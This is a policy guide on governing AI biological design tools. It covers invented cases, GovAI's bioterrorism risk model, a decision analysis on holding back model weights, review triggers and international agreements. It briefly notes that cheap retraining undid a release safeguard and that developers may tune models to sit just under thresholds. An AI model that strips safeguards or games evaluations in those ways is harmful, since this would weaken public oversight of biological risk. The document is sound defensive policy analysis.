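Severity and added capability come first because checking them will rule out most tools with little effort. The question about the weights comes next so that officials don't spend months on an access rule that cannot work. Burden and reversibility come last because they depend on the particular measure, and officials can't choose a measure until they know what would be effective.

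### Three invented tools

A university has published a model that improves enzymes for breaking down plastic. A company runs a protein-design service for drug developers on its own servers. A research consortium has trained a model on new measurements of human viruses to help design vaccines in advance. It plans to publish the weights in four months. All the details in the table are invented.

| Question | Enzyme model | Protein-design service | Virus model |
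|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low | Moderate: it might help someone improve a toxin | High: it might help someone make a virus harder to control |
| Added capability | Very little | Some: it does slightly better than free tools in a proxy test | A great deal: it is about three years ahead of public tools |
| Open weights | Yes | No | No |
| Working safeguard | Not needed | Yes, identity checks and a filter, while the weights stay on the server | Only on a hosted service; cheap retraining undid the one meant for open release |
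| Useful projects burdened | Thousands | About 300, mostly delayed by a day | About 40, most of which could use a hosted version |
| Reversible | Yes, but the researchers would not recover the lost time | Yes, the company can drop the checks | Yes, if the restriction expires after a year |
| Response | Routine reassessment only | Voluntary guidance, and a legal duty to give notice before releasing the weights | Approval before release, with managed access in the meantime |

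The first question rules out the enzyme model from further consideration. The service is more worrying, but its existing safeguards work and the company has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, so guidance can cover its daily operation. Publishing the weights would change the situation, so the government legally requires the company to give advance notice if it decides to do so.

The virus model warrants the strictest step because the harm it could cause is severe, it is far more capable than public tools, and its developers still control it. If the country has no approval law, officials could ask the consortium to delay publication and offer to pay for hosting, or they could use a condition in the consortium's grant, if it has a suitable one.

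The choice of step depends on whether an equivalent tool is already public, as well as on how severe the risk is. If another group had posted an equivalent virus model last month, restricting the consortium's copy would achieve very little. The government would do better to help DNA screeners test their software against the public model. A very dangerous public tool can therefore end up with fewer restrictions than a moderately dangerous one that nobody has released.

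### Why some steps run together

DNA screening and defences against epidemics apply to all three cases, since they work whichever tool an attacker uses. Other steps have to start early because stricter steps depend on them. An approval office needs evaluators, who learn by assessing tools closely, and it can offer managed access only if somebody has built a platform for it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports similar advice from a meeting of more than 50 specialists in Washington in June 2025. The specialists considered safeguards on models necessary but insufficient, and favoured adding monitoring, preparedness and checks on supply chains. Some described the ability to detect problems early as "no-regret", because it reduces harm in many scenarios.

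Even those measures can work poorly. BioWatch, an American programme to detect biological agents released in cities, often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes, which undermined trust in it. Officials therefore need to ask what each measure depends on and how it could fail. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 workshop where participants did this for their own proposals.

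### GovAI's model of bioterrorism risk

To judge whether a restriction is worth its burden, officials need at least a rough estimate of the harm it might prevent. GovAI has a model for estimating the harm from one threat, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors to give expected deaths per year. Four of them vary with people's training, and the table gives GovAI's central estimates, assuming people get no further help from AI.

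| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed in real conditions, without being stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |

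Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives about 0.0087 successful releases a year. The fifth factor is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, which GovAI puts at 20%. The annual chance of such an epidemic is therefore about 0.17%. The sixth factor is the number of deaths if one occurs, about 2.5 million.

GovAI's published results are an annual chance of 0.15% and 2,000 expected deaths, with a range of 146 to 35,000 expected deaths. These results differ from what you get by multiplying the factors together, presumably because GovAI simulated a range of values for each factor.

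In a scenario where AI coaches people through laboratory work and planning, expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year by GovAI's estimate, or 8,000 by the median estimate of its outside reviewers. Using the central values, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk today but only about 18% in that scenario, because many more graduates could succeed.

Design tools affect the model's results mainly by changing the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. If AI also helped attackers find viruses with epidemic potential, GovAI's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000. An official can also use the model for the more modest purpose of identifying which factor a tool would change. For example, a tool that raised the chance of an epidemic from 20% to 30% would increase expected deaths by half, if nothing else changed.

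The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. GovAI also rates the evidence as weak for three of the six factors: laboratory success, the number of people who would try, and the chance of an epidemic. Intelligence agencies may be able to improve the evidence on how many people would try. The model is more useful for finding out why two advisers disagree than for producing a number to put in a law.

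### Acting now or waiting a year

Consider the virus model again. The government can restrict it now and study it for a year, or let the consortium publish it and study it anyway. Either way, officials will know after a year whether it is dangerous, but they can't recall the weights if they have let the release go ahead. Suppose that:

- there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous;
- if it is, open release would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year until somebody else publishes an equivalent model;
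- a restriction would prevent half of those deaths;
- a restriction would cost 100 lives a year by slowing medical research, and the government would lift it after a year if the model proved harmless.

The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from GovAI. If the model's developer has a three-year lead over other developers, restricting the model now would prevent 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 3 = 150 expected deaths. The restriction would also lead to 100 deaths in the first year, and a 10% chance that it continues for two more years adds 0.1 × 100 × 2 = 20 expected deaths. The total is 120, which is 30 fewer than the restriction would prevent, so acting now is better.

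The answer changes if the lead is shorter.

| Years until an equivalent model is public | Deaths prevented by acting now | Deaths caused by slower research | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | Wait |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | Wait |
| 3 | 150 | 120 | Act now |
| 5 | 250 | 140 | Act now |

The two choices are equal at a lead of two and a quarter years. With a three-year lead, the better choice would also change if open release caused fewer than 800 deaths a year instead of 1,000. GovAI's highest estimate for its most worrying scenario is more than 300 times its lowest, so nobody could be confident that the number is 1,000 rather than 800.

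Reducing the burden may help officials more than refining the estimate of risk. If the government paid for a hosted version and reduced the loss to 20 lives a year, acting now would be better even with a one-year lead, because it would save 50 lives and lose 20. If the consortium voluntarily agreed to withhold the weights for a year, the government could wait for the study without losing control of the model.

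### Setting triggers in advance

Governments can avoid repeating the whole argument for every tool by deciding beforehand how they will respond to particular findings. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people who disagree about whether the danger is near can still adopt such commitments, because they only have to agree on what should happen if it arrives.

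This idea had strong support at a workshop that RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held in Paris on 11 February 2025, with about 25 specialists from government, industry and research. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney et al., 2025) reports that participants wanted specific, measurable indicators instead of broad scenarios, so that governments could act in time even when they couldn't quantify the whole risk. According to NTI, participants also wanted technical experts to agree on which capabilities pose an unacceptable risk, and wanted political support for those limits.

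The following triggers are suggestions for biological tools, not the workshop's own.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An unreleased tool does a named dangerous task much better than any public tool, in a proxy test | Tighten: hold the release for review |
| Independent testers undo a safeguard within the agreed budget | Tighten: stop accepting that safeguard as grounds for release |
| AI agents let untrained people operate a tool that used to need experts | Tighten: reassess the tool and require identity checks on hosted versions |
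| An equivalent tool becomes public | Loosen: lift the restriction on release |
| Two tests in a row find no meaningful advantage over public tools | Loosen: end the restriction |
| A new safeguard withstands independent attack | Loosen: allow wider release with that safeguard |

"Much better" needs a number, which will differ from task to task. GovAI's thresholds are precise. One is a trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a laboratory procedure. Another requires experts to produce a viral design that a panel considers comparable to the virus behind COVID-19. A government that ran the second test literally might create the design it feared, so it should use a harmless proxy instead.

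Ministers should choose the triggers and responses, because these involve judgements about how much risk the public should bear. A panel of independent scientists should decide whether a finding meets a trigger. If ministers did both, they could avoid an unpopular restriction by disputing the evidence. A hold of up to 90 days could start automatically when the panel decides that a trigger has been met, while a longer restriction should need a minister's approval and written reasons.

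Halstead wanted literature-based assessments to be repeated so that governments would know if and when to adopt stricter policies. It would be reasonable to review the list of tools every six months and the rules every year, with an immediate review after a major release or a credible attempt at misuse. Frequent reviews achieve little if the evidence is old, so reviewers also need money for new tests. One participant at the Washington meeting observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and tested AI models from 2022.

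Triggers can also give false reassurance. Developers may adjust a model until it scores just below a threshold, and a list of triggers covers only the dangers that someone foresaw. The government should therefore keep the power to briefly delay an unexpected release, subject to appeal.

### Whether to follow the steps in order

A cautious government might take each step only after the previous one had failed. The biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, quoted in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), favoured understanding what biological models can do before regulating them. Bloomfield and colleagues were more willing to regulate, provided that mandatory evaluation covered only a narrow set of advanced models.

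Following the steps in order protects researchers from rules based on guesses. The American compute threshold of 2023 was such a rule, because the government wrote the definition before it knew which tools were dangerous. But a strict sequence is slow. If closer assessment took a year, safeguard research two years, a trial of voluntary guidance eighteen months and a new law another year, binding rules would take five and a half years. By then, developers would probably have replaced most of today's leading tools.

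The two approaches suit different tools. For the wide class, a government can take the steps in order, because most tools pose little danger and a premature rule would burden thousands of scientists. For a few unreleased tools with a demonstrated and severe capability, it should go straight to a firm rule with a narrow definition and an expiry date. It can pass the enabling law before any such tool exists and apply it only once a tool meets a trigger.

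### What one country can do and what needs agreement

A country acting alone can set conditions for its own developers and grantees, require DNA screening for sales within its borders, and build defences, as Britain plans to do through the AI Biosecurity Lab that the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026. Screening and defences protect a country's people even if other governments do nothing. Restrictions on a tool work only until a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent, so imposing them without other countries makes sense mainly for a country with a long technical lead.

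The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious treaty to build on. It has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen it must cover AI-enabled risks. INHR proposes that governments create a process to give the Convention's members scientific advice on AI and other new technologies. It also recommends that each government name an official contact for such risks and share information about threats.

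An agreement to restrict tools would be much harder to verify. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls designing verification the central unsolved problem, because files and biological samples are far harder to account for than the material in nuclear weapons. An inspector can't prove that a laboratory has no hidden copy of a model. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on using AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

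That criticism is weaker against narrower forms of cooperation. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that states usually begin with practical ways to reduce risk and build larger systems from there, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. Its suggestions for advanced AI include incident reporting, testing before deployment and a compute threshold. The first two could work for biological tools, but a compute threshold would miss many of the most worrying ones.

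Several groups have proposed places to hold these discussions. According to RAND, participants in the Paris workshop suggested "coalitions of the willing", with contacts at the World Health Organization and UN institutes, and discussed expanding the international network of AI safety institutes. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings specialists together unofficially. Teran reports that two of its working groups involved more than 50 people from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations.

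Unofficial meetings can continue when governments are barely talking, but they can't make binding commitments. In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference had senior leaders work through a fictional epidemic in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. O'Prey and Teran concluded from the exercise, in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, that governments need an official international forum and should avoid undue constraints on science.

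A forum could start with shared proxy tests, so that results from different countries can be compared. Governments could then agree to warn each other before a developer releases a tool that meets a trigger. The warning should give the kind of capability but not how to obtain it, since a rival government might otherwise learn which model to steal. After that, the few countries able to build similar tools could agree to withhold them, even without full verification, because an open release is easy to see.

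### Common errors

If a government waits for answers that no safe test can provide, it will never act. It can instead adopt a measure with an expiry date and, while it is in force, study the questions that research can answer.

Regulating every biological design tool because of a few would add long delays and make the serious applications harder to find among harmless ones. If the government delayed each tool's release by 60 days, the delays would total about 186 years for the 1,131 tools that the Index's assessors found, compared with about two years for the 13 that they rated Red.

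A worrying paper creates pressure to restrict the tool it describes, even when the weights are already public. Restricting it at that point would mainly affect researchers who obey the law.

Fear of blame can make an approval office too cautious, and it also discourages officials from lifting restrictions. A rule restricting a tool should therefore expire unless the regulator can show that the tool is still more capable than those anyone can download.
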